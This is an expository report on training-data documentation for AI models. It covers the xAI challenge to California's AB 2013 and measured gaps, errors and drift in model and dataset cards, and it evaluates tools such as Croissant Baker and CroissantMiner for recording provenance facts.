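Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's argument that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good training data, and that the law would "eviscerate" their trade secrets. xAI also claims that the law is too vague, takes its property without compensation and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

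On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The trade news site PPC Land reports that xAI's fear of enforcement was real enough for it to bring the case, but that its property claim was too abstract. Judge Bernal also said the summaries were probably commercial speech, which US courts let states regulate more freely than political speech.

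xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the duty remains in force. California argues that it asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a decision in California's favour would leave the constitutional questions open.

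The trade-secret objection is serious because finding out which sources improve a model can take many expensive experiments, and a competitor could copy a published list of the best ones in an afternoon. xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account. Winning the case two years later would help little, because a secret is hard to restore once it is public. The EU accepted much of this argument in its template, which requires very little detail about licensed data and none about the exact mix of sources.

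However, this objection applies only to publishing details and doesn't excuse a developer from keeping them. Article 53(1)(a) already separates the two by requiring a fuller file that only authorities can request. A developer could also publish a signed commitment to its hidden data. Outsiders can't easily judge the objection because secrecy also helps a developer that fears copyright lawsuits, and the developer has no reason to say which motive matters more.

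### Orr's criticism

Will Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (October 2026) that more detail would not be enough, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why somebody put it there, and so gives people little basis for challenging the choice. For example, AI companies don't disclose how their crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A list of domains would show that these sites dominate, but not whether the developer preferred them or left the crawler on its default settings.

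Orr also objects that teams build datasets by trial and error but document the process as a series of orderly steps. Readers never learn that the team considered other options, so the result looks inevitable. Orr calls the existing disclosures vague and notes that training data was also among the most opaque subjects in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The first criticism applies fairly to the public summaries but less so to the laws as a whole. California asks developers how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. OpenAI replied that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any text. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep a confidential file that includes the reasons for key design choices and how they selected the data. A regulator can therefore ask the questions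 Orr cares about, although the people in the data can't read the answers.

The second criticism is harder to answer, and a stricter duty to update could make the problem worse. Each revision lets a company's lawyers soften the account after they have learned which choices caused trouble. Dated notes from the time of each decision, kept with the data lineage records, would be better evidence than a polished summary. EU law requires documentation for high-risk systems to exist before release, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to record their reasons while they are choosing the data.

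## How complete, accurate and current published records are

Enforcement, signatures and legal duties cost money, and their value depends on how badly hand-written records fail without them. An entry can be missing, wrong from the start, or out of date because the data later changed. For a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, a card with no document count has a missing entry, and a card that gives 2,000,000 has a wrong one.

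Most studies count missing entries, because a program can find blank fields on thousands of cards. There is less evidence about wrong or outdated entries, because finding a wrong entry requires a second source to compare it with, and finding an outdated one requires the history of both the record and the data.

### What open models leave out

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined the 97,940 models on Hugging Face that had more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on the site. They ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, on each model. The tool collects what the model's page and files contain and arranges it as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Nobody observes the training or signs the result, so these AIBOMs can only be as complete as the documentation they draw on.

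The tool also scores each AIBOM out of 100. The average was 54, which overstates how complete the documentation is, because every AIBOM gets 20 points for basics such as a format name and a serial number. The fields that usually come from a model card were under 20% complete on average.

| Field in the AIBOM | Share of models that have it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
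| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 models had a statement of intended use. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found an intended-use section on 52% of the 378 Hugging Face cards they sampled, although many of these sections were empty. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, which probably explains the zero for intended use and for six other model card fields. The figure for datasets is more believable because Hugging Face gives developers a separate field for listing them.

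Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 had one with more than placeholder text, so counting blank fields can make the records look more complete than they are.

The most important result for an audit of training data is that about 60% of these models named no dataset. Less popular models name datasets even less often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust the Label* that 7.1% of all Hugging Face models declare their training datasets. Even when a model card names a dataset, the name may not be enough to find it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to match 12,514 dataset names from model cards to datasets on Hugging Face and failed for 2,321 of them, nearly one in five. Developers often leave out part of the name, such as the organisation that published the dataset.

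Gaps also tend to occur together. Almost a fifth of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample had no licence, dataset or paper, and only 2.9% of those mentioned technical limitations, compared with 49% of the models that had both a paper and a dataset. This suggests that nobody spent time on the worst records.

### What large companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes/no questions about what they disclose. Twelve questions were about how each company acquired its training data, such as its main licensed sources, and five were about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages.

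| Company | Acquiring the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The averages were 31% and 15%, but without IBM they would be 25% and 8%. IBM was also the only company to name its licensed data sources, which weakens the argument that no commercial developer can realistically do so. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask for this information more often than ChatGPT's users do.

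In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score on all 100 questions fell to about 41, from 58 in 2024. The two years are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new questions, made several old ones stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Companies have also become less willing to take part, which is better evidence of a decline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year.

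The index measures what companies publish, so a company such as OpenAI could have an excellent internal manifest of its data and still score 0%. An active record would not fill the public gaps by itself, because the company would still have to decide to publish it. The scores date from before OpenAI and Google published their EU summaries, whose template asks for at least a rough size of the training data.

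### Earlier counts

In July 2022, when Hugging Face was much smaller, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found cards for 40% of its 55,280 models and 28% of its 6,758 datasets. Of the 321 dataset cards they read, only 18% included information on who had produced the source data, 12% on who had labelled it, and 41% on licensing. Many authors had left the space under the headings in Hugging Face's template empty.

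Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found model cards for about 43% of 74,970 models. Those models accounted for 90% of downloads, so the missing cards mattered less to users than the count suggests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

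The contents of model cards have been a bigger problem than the number of cards. In the sample from 2022, 74% of cards had a section on training, but only a third of those sections discussed the training data. Limitations were covered on 17% of cards. Only 2% covered environmental impact, and in 85% of those cases the software that built the model had apparently written the text. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that about 80% of the models it examined had no details about the training process.

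Documentation also shrinks when people adapt a model and publish the result. The new model card is on average about half as long as the original, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). This need not be a fault if the new card links to the old one, but readers then depend on someone else to keep the old card available and correct.

Filling the gaps can be quick. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. The employee could presumably describe only what was already public or easy to find out, so writing cards this way would not reveal an undisclosed dataset.

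### Licences that change along the way

Researchers can look for wrong entries on a large scale by comparing a dataset's licence with those of the models and software built from it. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. They grouped licences by what they require. For example, a permissive licence allows almost any reuse, while a share-alike licence requires anything made from the work to carry the same terms.

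In 62% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. Such a gap often becomes misleading further along, as 89% of the chains whose dataset had no licence continued to a model that had one. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 of the GitHub applications use, has the permissive Apache-2.0 licence. Of its 21 listed training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms, but a developer who reads only the model's label would not learn this.

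Restrictions also disappear when every product in a chain has a licence. In those chains, permissive terms reached the application 95% of the time and share-alike terms less than 5% of the time. Some licences written for machine learning forbid uses such as surveillance, but only 4% of applications built on models with such licences kept those terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) calls this "license drift". Here, drift means that the licence label changes from one product to the next, whereas a record drifts when it is not updated to match changes in its data.

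A model with a different licence from its data is not necessarily mislabelled, because developers often argue that US copyright law lets them train on a work without following its licence, and courts have reached different conclusions. Popular datasets also weigh heavily in these figures, because each appears in thousands of chains and its missing licence is counted every time. One tenth of the unlicensed datasets, including ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, produced 89% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked. The problem may therefore come from a small number of bad records that many people have relied on. The study covers only models that declare their data.

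A model's licence is poor evidence of how its training data is licensed, and the dataset's own label may be no better. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. The books' authors and publishers had never agreed to that licence, and a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

The label would have given a developer little protection in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the outcome depended on how the company had obtained its files. A US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

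*Permissive-Washing*, by Jewitt and colleagues, summarises the best-known audit of dataset licences, which the Data Provenance Initiative carried out. The audit found that many datasets had no explicit licence and that some permissive labels conflicted with the underlying sources. The audit also found that hosting sites had labelled some datasets more permissively than their creators intended.

*Permissive-Washing* tests whether a permissive label comes with the documents that the licence requires. Of 1,015 datasets with such a label, 3.5% included the full text of the licence, and 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications on GitHub, 74% had both. A label without these documents may still be what the creator intended, so these figures are better evidence of missing paperwork than of false labels. Without the documents, however, an auditor has nothing to check the label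 against.

There is much less evidence about how often entries on subjects other than licensing are false. Researchers can easily count blank consent fields, but to check whether a filled one is accurate, they would have to contact the people in the data.

### Cards and files that change at different times

Few studies directly measure whether a card is still accurate after the files change. Several count edits instead, which is easier but doesn't show whether the card is accurate.

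*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) recorded nearly 1.3 million file changes across 52,227 language models. About 41% were to the models, 34% to data and configuration files, and 11% to documentation. Documentation's share was smaller in the ordinary software projects studied in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026), where only 0.8% of proposed changes edited the README, the page that explains the project to users.

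These gaps don't necessarily mean that the documentation is out of date, because most changes to a program or dataset don't make its documentation false. Correcting a spelling mistake in one document doesn't require an edit to the card, but deleting a single file can make several statements on the card untrue. Many developers also publish each new version of a model as a separate project, so they may change the old files less often.

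*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) comes closer to measuring drift. It covered 380,000 models and over 2.5 million saved sets of changes on Hugging Face, and found that developers frequently edited the model file and its README together. The study takes this as a sign that they keep documentation current, which is plausible, though some of these cases may be first uploads that add both files at once. The study did not analyze the text changes in READMEs, so its results don't show whether an author corrected the description of the training data or just added a citation.

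*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) takes the opposite view, that major updates to a model rarely lead to updated documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) gives this some indirect support. It traced several mistakes in machine-written cards to pairs of contradictory files in the same project, so at least one file in each pair must have been wrong or out of date. But neither this finding nor the two Hugging Face datasets whose recorded counts didn't match their files show how often documentation goes out of date.

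### How to measure drift

Hugging Face stores the history of a dataset's card alongside that of its files, so a researcher could measure drift in public datasets as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of datasets that have cards, including some with few downloads.
2. For every saved version, compute the facts that software can find in the files, such as the number of examples, the file names and the columns.
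3. Compare them with the card as it stood in that version. An entry that was false from the start is wrong, while one that was true and became false has drifted.
4. Record how many days passed before somebody corrected each drifted entry, if anybody did.
5. Have people read a smaller sample of cards and judge the written explanations in the same way.

The main result would be a simple fraction:

drift rate = changes that made a true entry false ÷ changes that required a new entry

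Suppose 1,000 dataset updates changed the number of examples. If authors corrected the card at the same time in 700 cases, the drift rate for that entry would be 30%. Counting edits could not show this, because it would mix those 1,000 updates with thousands of others that needed no edit. The researcher should also report the delay, since a card wrong for an hour does less harm than one wrong for a year.

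The fraction would probably differ a lot between fields. It also would not cover private corpora, which the developer would have to measure or let an auditor measure. Outsiders can only check whether they could notice a change at all. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out a scorecard for companies that offer models online, covering, for example, whether a customer can choose an exact version that won't change and whether a public log describes changes in the model's behaviour. A company could do well on all of these and still have an outdated record of its training data.

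### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

A record can also become outdated when a dataset's status changes but its files stay the same. DukeMTMC contained surveillance video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. Its creators had not obtained consent from the people filmed. The dataset went offline in June 2019 after the *Financial Times* and researchers drew attention to it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reported that a year later people could still download copies and were using them in scientific papers.

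*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study that followed DukeMTMC and the face photograph collection MS-Celeb-1M after they were withdrawn. Both remained available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets, and published papers used them hundreds of times. An earlier study cited in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M. These counts are several years old, but *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still called the use of withdrawn datasets "not uncommon", even in peer-reviewed work.

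Modified copies are the hardest to trace. During the pandemic, researchers added masks to faces from withdrawn collections to improve face recognition. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) notes that such derived datasets lose the original's warnings. A content hash would identify only exact copies, so an auditor would need a record of the masked image's lineage to connect it to the withdrawn original.

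*Benchmark Data Repositories* suggests that hosting sites replace a withdrawn dataset with a permanent page that gives its original metadata and the reasons for withdrawal. A training system could look up that page if the copy in its corpus still carried the dataset's identifier.

### When the data falls behind the world

A record can match its files perfectly and still describe text that somebody has since corrected. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (October 2026) looked for such text in four public datasets. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the method and expected results of each step before running it. The corrections came from official sources: EU corrigenda, which correct mistakes in laws; lists of verified errors published by the editors of Internet standards; and retractions by scientific journals.

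| Training dataset | What Gracia searched for | What the dataset contained |
|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources (EU law) | 2,082 corrected passages | 1,989 in their uncorrected form (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (French and Italian web pages) | 1,764 corrected passages | At least 124 uncorrected (7.0%) |
| Sample of FineWeb (English web pages) | 2,321 errors in Internet standards | At least 60 uncorrected (2.6%) |
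| peS2o (scientific papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 (32%), most with no mention of the retraction |

EurlexResources collects laws as the EU first published them, which helps explain the first figure. A datasheet that said so would be accurate, and every file would match its hash, but the data would still be out of date. The dataset lacks metadata linking each document to its correction.

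In a random sample of 100 corrections from EurlexResources, 46 fixed a serious error, such as one in a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. The number falls to 20 without the debatable cases about scope. The French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two.

Gracia then asked five language models 59 questions about serious errors, without giving them any documents. More than half of the 295 answers gave neither the uncorrected nor the corrected version. Of the 127 that gave one, 45% gave the uncorrected version. When Gracia showed the models both passages and asked which one applied, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, barely above chance. When each passage was labelled with its date and as either the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time.

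This result is encouraging for metadata, but the test was easy because the label almost revealed the answer. The test also put the label in the question, so it doesn't show that labelling the training data would help. Gracia also didn't show that the models' mistakes came from these datasets. Contrary to Gracia's prediction, a model trained on the legal data did not favour the uncorrected passages more than the model it was built from did.

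The study has other weaknesses, most of which it reports. Claude, an AI model, did nearly all the reading and judging, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked selected examples. Six quality checks failed. After one of these failures, Gracia changed the search rule behind the 95.5% figure, and the new rule passed a check on 30 fresh cases. The result for Internet standards depends heavily on how dates are tested, since a stricter test leaves two errors instead of 60. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool and has filed patent applications. The finding about EU law still seems solid, because the dataset apparently contains no corrigenda.

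The missing links between documents and their corrections already exist in other sources. The EU's legal database connects laws to their corrigenda, the editors of Internet standards publish errata for them in machine-readable form, and Crossref, which registers scientific papers, lists retractions. Shortly before training, a developer could use software to look up each document in these sources and save the dated result in the manifest. A correction that appears after the training run belongs in the manifest for the next snapshot.

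## Which facts about training data software can record

Published records lack some facts that a program could have recorded, such as a dataset's exact name, and some that no program could have supplied, such as whether people consented. How much of a datasheet a developer can make active depends on how many of its questions are about the first kind of fact.

Software can compute some facts about training data from the files, such as the number of documents, and anyone who has the same files can repeat the calculation years later. It can capture other facts only while the dataset is being built. For example, if a crawler doesn't save the address of each page and the time it fetched it, the files may contain no record of either. The remaining facts are asserted facts, which a person has to state.

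The table sorts representative questions from the seven groups that Gebru and colleagues proposed.

| Group | Computable from the files | Capturable from the process | Asserted by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Nothing | Nothing | Purpose, funding |
| Composition | Number of items, formats, blanks, exact duplicates | Which larger set a sample came from | Whether the sample is representative |
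| Collection | Dates printed in the documents | Source address, collection date, sampling method | Consent, notice to the people in the data |
| Preprocessing | Whether the raw files still exist | Filters applied, settings, items removed | Reasons for choosing those filters |
| Uses | Nothing | Training runs that loaded the data | Suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Distribution | Whether there is a licence file | Date of each release | Whether the licence is valid |
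| Maintenance | Differences between two versions | Date of each update | Plans for future updates and old versions |

Many questions belong in more than one column. For example, Gebru and colleagues ask what information is missing from individual items and why. A script can count the blanks but can't explain them. They also ask whether the data was created around the time it was collected, because a recent crawl may contain old news articles. The crawler's log records when a page was collected, but an article's date has to come from the page itself, which may have the wrong date or none.

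### Facts that are lost if nobody saves them

RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, is a standard test for software that sorts documents into types. A program can count the pages labelled "letter". But *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) points out that nobody documented who assigned the original labels, and that the creators never published definitions of the 16 categories. The available evidence suggests that library staff applied the labels.

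Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions before they could check the labels. They then reviewed all 400,000 and judged about 10.5% wrong. They also found that about 35% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Software can search for near-duplicates, but a person has to decide how similar two pages must be to count as near-duplicates.

Process facts may also differ between two users of the same dataset. CommonPool is a public list of 12.8 billion web addresses of images, with captions, and each user downloads the images with a script. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, explain that the script blurs any face that the dataset creators' software detected, but users can easily turn this off. Some images have also disappeared from the web since the list came out. Two companies' copies may therefore differ in which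 images they contain and whether faces are blurred, so the record has to come from each company's own download.

### Claims of absence

Some of the most important entries in a datasheet are claims that something is not in the data, such as "contains no personal data". Proving this claim requires a search that misses nothing, because a single passport number would make it false.

Larson and Leach compared four commercial and free detectors with a human count. Nine people had read the RVL-CDIP pages and found 15,956 with sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. About half of the pages had only one reader, so the true number may be higher. The detectors' recall, the share of pages with a Social Security number that they found, ranged from 70% to 97%.

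Suppose 2,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 contain a Social Security number, and the detectors do as well on the corpus as they did on the tobacco pages. The developer removes every document they flag.

| Detector | Recall | Found and removed | Left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 97% | 1,940 | 60 |
| Google DLP | 93% | 1,860 | 140 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 77% | 1,540 | 460 |
| Microsoft Azure | 70% | 1,400 | 600 |

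If the developer runs the same detector again, it will probably find nothing, because the remaining documents are the ones it missed the first time. It would then be true that the scan found no Social Security numbers, even though the corpus would still contain some in all four cases.

A developer who knows the recall *r* can at least estimate what is left. If the first scan found *k* documents, then

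documents left ≈ *k* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

For Presidio, that is 1,940 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 60 documents. If its recall is really 70%, and it still found 1,940, about 830 documents would remain. To measure recall, people have to label a sample by hand, preferably from the same corpus. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives a recall of about 95% as a practical benchmark for removing identities from clinical notes, which are highly sensitive. At that rate, 100 of the 2,000 documents would remain.

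The estimate is also valid only for the types of data that the detector looks for. Larson and Leach's team recorded 11 types, including home addresses, places of birth and health status, but seven of the 11 were types that none of the four detectors could find. For those seven, recall is zero, so a clean result is no evidence that the data is absent. *REDACT* (2026), a test set covering 51 types of personal information in 25 languages, points out that a good overall score can hide this kind of failure. It adds that earlier public test sets did not record whether a mention was a real disclosure or, for example, a hypothetical one.

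Detectors also raise false alarms. Hong and colleagues ran Presidio on a random 0.1% of CommonPool and found that it flagged random strings of digits as identity or account numbers, so they checked the flagged items by hand before counting them. Cleaning can create more false alarms. Larson and Leach replaced each Social Security number with an invented one in a valid format, so a scan of their cleaned pages could still flag many numbers, none of them real. An auditor could identify the invented numbers only from a record of the replacements.

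Even a perfect detector could not determine whether a corpus contains "personal data", because that is a legal term. EU law counts information about an identifiable person as personal data even if it is on a public website, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. A photograph that somebody posted openly could therefore be personal data under EU law but not under California's, and a lawyer would have to decide which law applies.

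CommonPool's datasheet calls it "highly likely" that the data includes sensitive material. In the CommonPool team's own tests, the face detector found about 91% of faces, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

An enforced record can include details of a scan instead of the developer's claim about the data. The manifest would list the detector and its version, the types it looked for, the snapshot it read, the number of documents it flagged, and its recall on a hand-labelled sample. Software can fill in most of this and stop a training run if nobody has scanned the current snapshot. An auditor would learn how thoroughly the developer had searched and could estimate how much the scan had missed.

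Software can prove some narrow claims that data is absent from a training set. If the manifest has a hash for every file, a program can confirm that none of those hashes appears in a published list of hashes from a withdrawn dataset. The claim covers only exact copies, so there is no need to estimate what share of copies the program missed.

### Croissant Baker and the facts in the files

*Croissant Baker* presents the most thorough test of how well software records the computable facts. The tool runs on the developer's own computer, so it suits hospital records and other data that nobody may upload. It works in four stages:

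1. It finds every file in a folder and computes each one's size and SHA-256 hash.
2. It passes each file to a component written for that format. Heart recordings, for example, split one signal across several files that make sense only together.
3. That component extracts the column names, data types and row counts, or the dimensions of an image.
4. The tool assembles the results into a Croissant file and checks that the file is valid.

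A person types in the description, licence, creators and limitations, so every value in the output comes either from the files or from explicit input. This matches the division between computable and asserted facts. In the paper's sample command, the statement that identifying details were removed from the patients' records is typed text, like the licence. The tool writes it to the same Croissant file as the hashes without verifying it.

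The developers tried the tool on more than 140 datasets. The largest, a collection of hospital records with 886 million rows, took 32 seconds on a laptop. They also compared its results with existing descriptions:

| Test data | What the tool got right |
|---|---|
| 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 papers | Valid file for 24; 97.9% of data types matched the authors' files |
| 55 genetics and drug research datasets | All 819 column names; 97.4% of data types |
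| Synthetic records of 10 patients | 97.8% of 406 data types matched the official standard |
| 51 brain imaging datasets | Valid file for all 51 |

The mismatches are mostly harmless. In the genetics data, all 21 came from people who had described whole-number columns as decimals. In the patient records, one mismatch came from the tool, which recorded a column as whole numbers because the 10 patients happened to have only whole numbers there, although the standard allows decimals. Software can describe only the values it finds, but someone writing a standard can allow for values that may come later.

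The comparison with NeurIPS papers is somewhat weaker than it looks. It covers only the 235 fields that appear in both descriptions, so a field missing from either doesn't count against the tool. All 25 datasets were on Hugging Face, which generates such descriptions automatically, so in many cases the test probably compared one program's output with another's.

A program can get even computable facts wrong when it guesses what a column means. Kaggle's automatic description of one intensive care dataset labelled four columns as dates, although they held the number of minutes since a patient's admission. *Croissant Baker* correctly recorded them as whole numbers. The one NeurIPS dataset it failed on used an unsupported format, and the tool reported that it had found no readable files instead of producing a wrong description.

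The developers also deliberately damaged some datasets by removing a file, renaming part of a recording and changing a column name. Validation detected all three changes, but each one altered the dataset's structure. Detecting a change that leaves the structure intact would require comparing hashes.

The output of *Croissant Baker* starts in the generated grade. It becomes an enforced record only if the developer's training job has to load its data through that output. *Croissant Baker* also doesn't fill in most of the datasheet, because it can't describe how people collected the data or chose the patients. The paper recommends datasheets for that information.

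### CroissantMiner and the facts in papers

Much of what a program can't find in a dataset's files is in the paper that introduced the dataset. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could extract this information. The model receives the full text of a paper and fills in 30 Croissant fields, 10 with basic facts and 20 on responsible AI, such as biases and limitations. It is instructed to use only what the paper states and to leave the other fields empty.

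The test set has 602 papers, and people checked the answers for 102 of them. Those 22 volunteers gave 9,595 ratings, at least three for each field of each paper. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1 on the 88 papers kept for the final test, at a cost of about 13 cents per paper. More capable models have come out since then and would probably do better. The differences between fields are more instructive than the average:

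| Field | Score | Papers that state it (of 88) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dataset | 0.98 | 88 |
| Intended uses | 0.98 | 88 |
| How the data was collected | 0.94 | 88 |
| Limitations | 0.87 | 85 |
| Collection dates | 0.74 | 24 |
| Known biases | 0.66 | 68 |
| Publisher | 0.62 | 71 |
| Sensitive personal information | 0.53 | 26 |
| Licence | 0.42 | 22 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.25 | 11 |

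Although intended use is an asserted fact, the model extracted it almost perfectly because every paper discusses it. Extracting an author's statement makes it easier to find but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Some of the fields an auditor would care about most are at the bottom of the table. Few papers state a licence, since authors usually put it on the dataset's web page. The system scored zero whenever it filled in a field that the paper did not cover, and Arda and colleagues found a systematic tendency to do this. They warn that this is especially harmful in the fields for biases, social impact and personal information, where a plausible guess looks like a disclosure by the paper's authors.

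Of the errors the volunteers found in the first drafts, 43% were incomplete answers, about 20% were correct information in the wrong field, and about 10% were made up. The single pass left 2.4% of the documented responsible AI fields empty. The four systems that split the work among several model calls left 11% to 15% empty, sometimes because one part of the system had put the answer under another heading.

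The scores for the 20 longer fields may be too high. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the consensus of human graders on 71.5% of a sample of 200 answers. Where they differed, the model's grade was usually more lenient.

People had trouble with some of the fields too. The volunteers agreed about the publisher slightly less often than chance would predict, because some took it to mean the website that hosts the dataset, some the conference and some the authors' employer. Software can require an entry in this field, but the entries will mean different things until somebody defines "publisher". In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards described the same difficulty with the term "rank".

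### MetaGAI and whole cards written by models

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the larger task of writing a complete model card or data card from a paper. They collected 2,541 sets of documents, each consisting of a paper and its GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Three small language models drafted a reference card from all three sources, and a larger one checked and merged the drafts. Ten other models then wrote cards from the paper alone, and three AI judges scored a sample from 1 to 5.

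The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 4.55 for model cards and 4.30 for data cards. Its output rarely included invented information, but it left out about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the data cards. All ten models did worse on data cards, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to papers that treat datasets as a side issue and include little about privacy, security or maintenance. On average, the models filled in fewer than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance.

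These figures measure agreement with reference cards that were also written by AI, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy than CroissantMiner's. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the reference cards at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, but they agreed with each other only moderately. The winning model had also selected the passages used to write the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage.

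*MetaGAI* shows why comparing several models' versions of the same card may not help an auditor catch errors. The three drafting models agreed especially closely on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained nothing on them and all three models produced similar filler. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

### Why generated text is not an active record

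A card written by a language model can be wrong from the start, and like any other text, it becomes outdated when the data changes. Suppose a paper describes a corpus of 1,000,000 documents and the team later removes 30,000. Rerunning *Croissant Baker* on the files would give the new count of 970,000, but rerunning a language model on the paper would still give 1,000,000, because the paper hasn't changed.

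Regenerating the text therefore helps only if the model's input includes something that changes with the data, such as the manifest or the team's change log. Even then, somebody has to compare the new text with the data. The wording may differ between runs even when nothing has changed, so a program that only compared two versions of the text would raise false alarms.

Software can copy counts and dates from the manifest without a language model. A language model is more useful for finding sentences that a change to the data may have made wrong, such as those in a paragraph on languages after the team has removed all the Spanish text. This check would put the paragraph in the checked grade, provided the team had measured how often the model missed such sentences.

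Even a card that was accurate and regularly regenerated would not be active in the 1980 sense, because training would run just as well without it.

### What software can enforce for an asserted fact

A training job can't test whether people consented, but it can require somebody to answer that question properly before it starts. For each asserted fact, the job would check five entries in the manifest: the answer, the name of the person who gave it, the date, the hash of the snapshot it applies to, and an expiry date.

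| What the job checks | What it prevents | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The field has an answer | A forgotten question | A false answer |
| A named, authorised person signed it | An answer nobody is responsible for | A signature from someone who didn't look |
| The date is before the run | A missing answer added afterwards | An answer based on old information |
| The hash matches the snapshot | An answer copied from another version | A wrong answer about the right version |
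| The expiry date has not passed | An answer nobody has reconsidered for years | A permission withdrawn last week |

Automatic updating can't keep written explanations current, but the hash shows when they need review. When the data changes, the old signature no longer matches, and somebody has to confirm or revise the answer. This would be impractical if each signature covered the whole corpus, because deleting one document would cancel every signature. Signing for each source separately would work better. If a corpus has 200 sources and three of them change, the team only has to review the answers for those three.

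An answer about training data can become outdated even if every file stays the same, because a website can change its terms or people can withdraw their consent. Annual expiry dates on answers would make someone recheck them, though if the period were too short, people would probably renew them without reading. An expired answer should block new training runs but stay in the records of earlier ones, because it shows what the developer relied on at the time.

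Software can use some asserted facts to control the data once a person has entered them. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the people in a dataset were told that their data would be deleted after a fixed period, and how the creators will enforce this. If an employee enters 31 December 2027, the job can automatically exclude those files from 1 January 2028. But if the promised date was the end of 2026, the job will use the files for a year too long.

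The wrong licence on the 80,000 documents in the example corpus would also pass all five checks. But an auditor would know from the signature whom to ask, and the employee who signed might have read the website's terms more carefully, knowing they could be asked about it.

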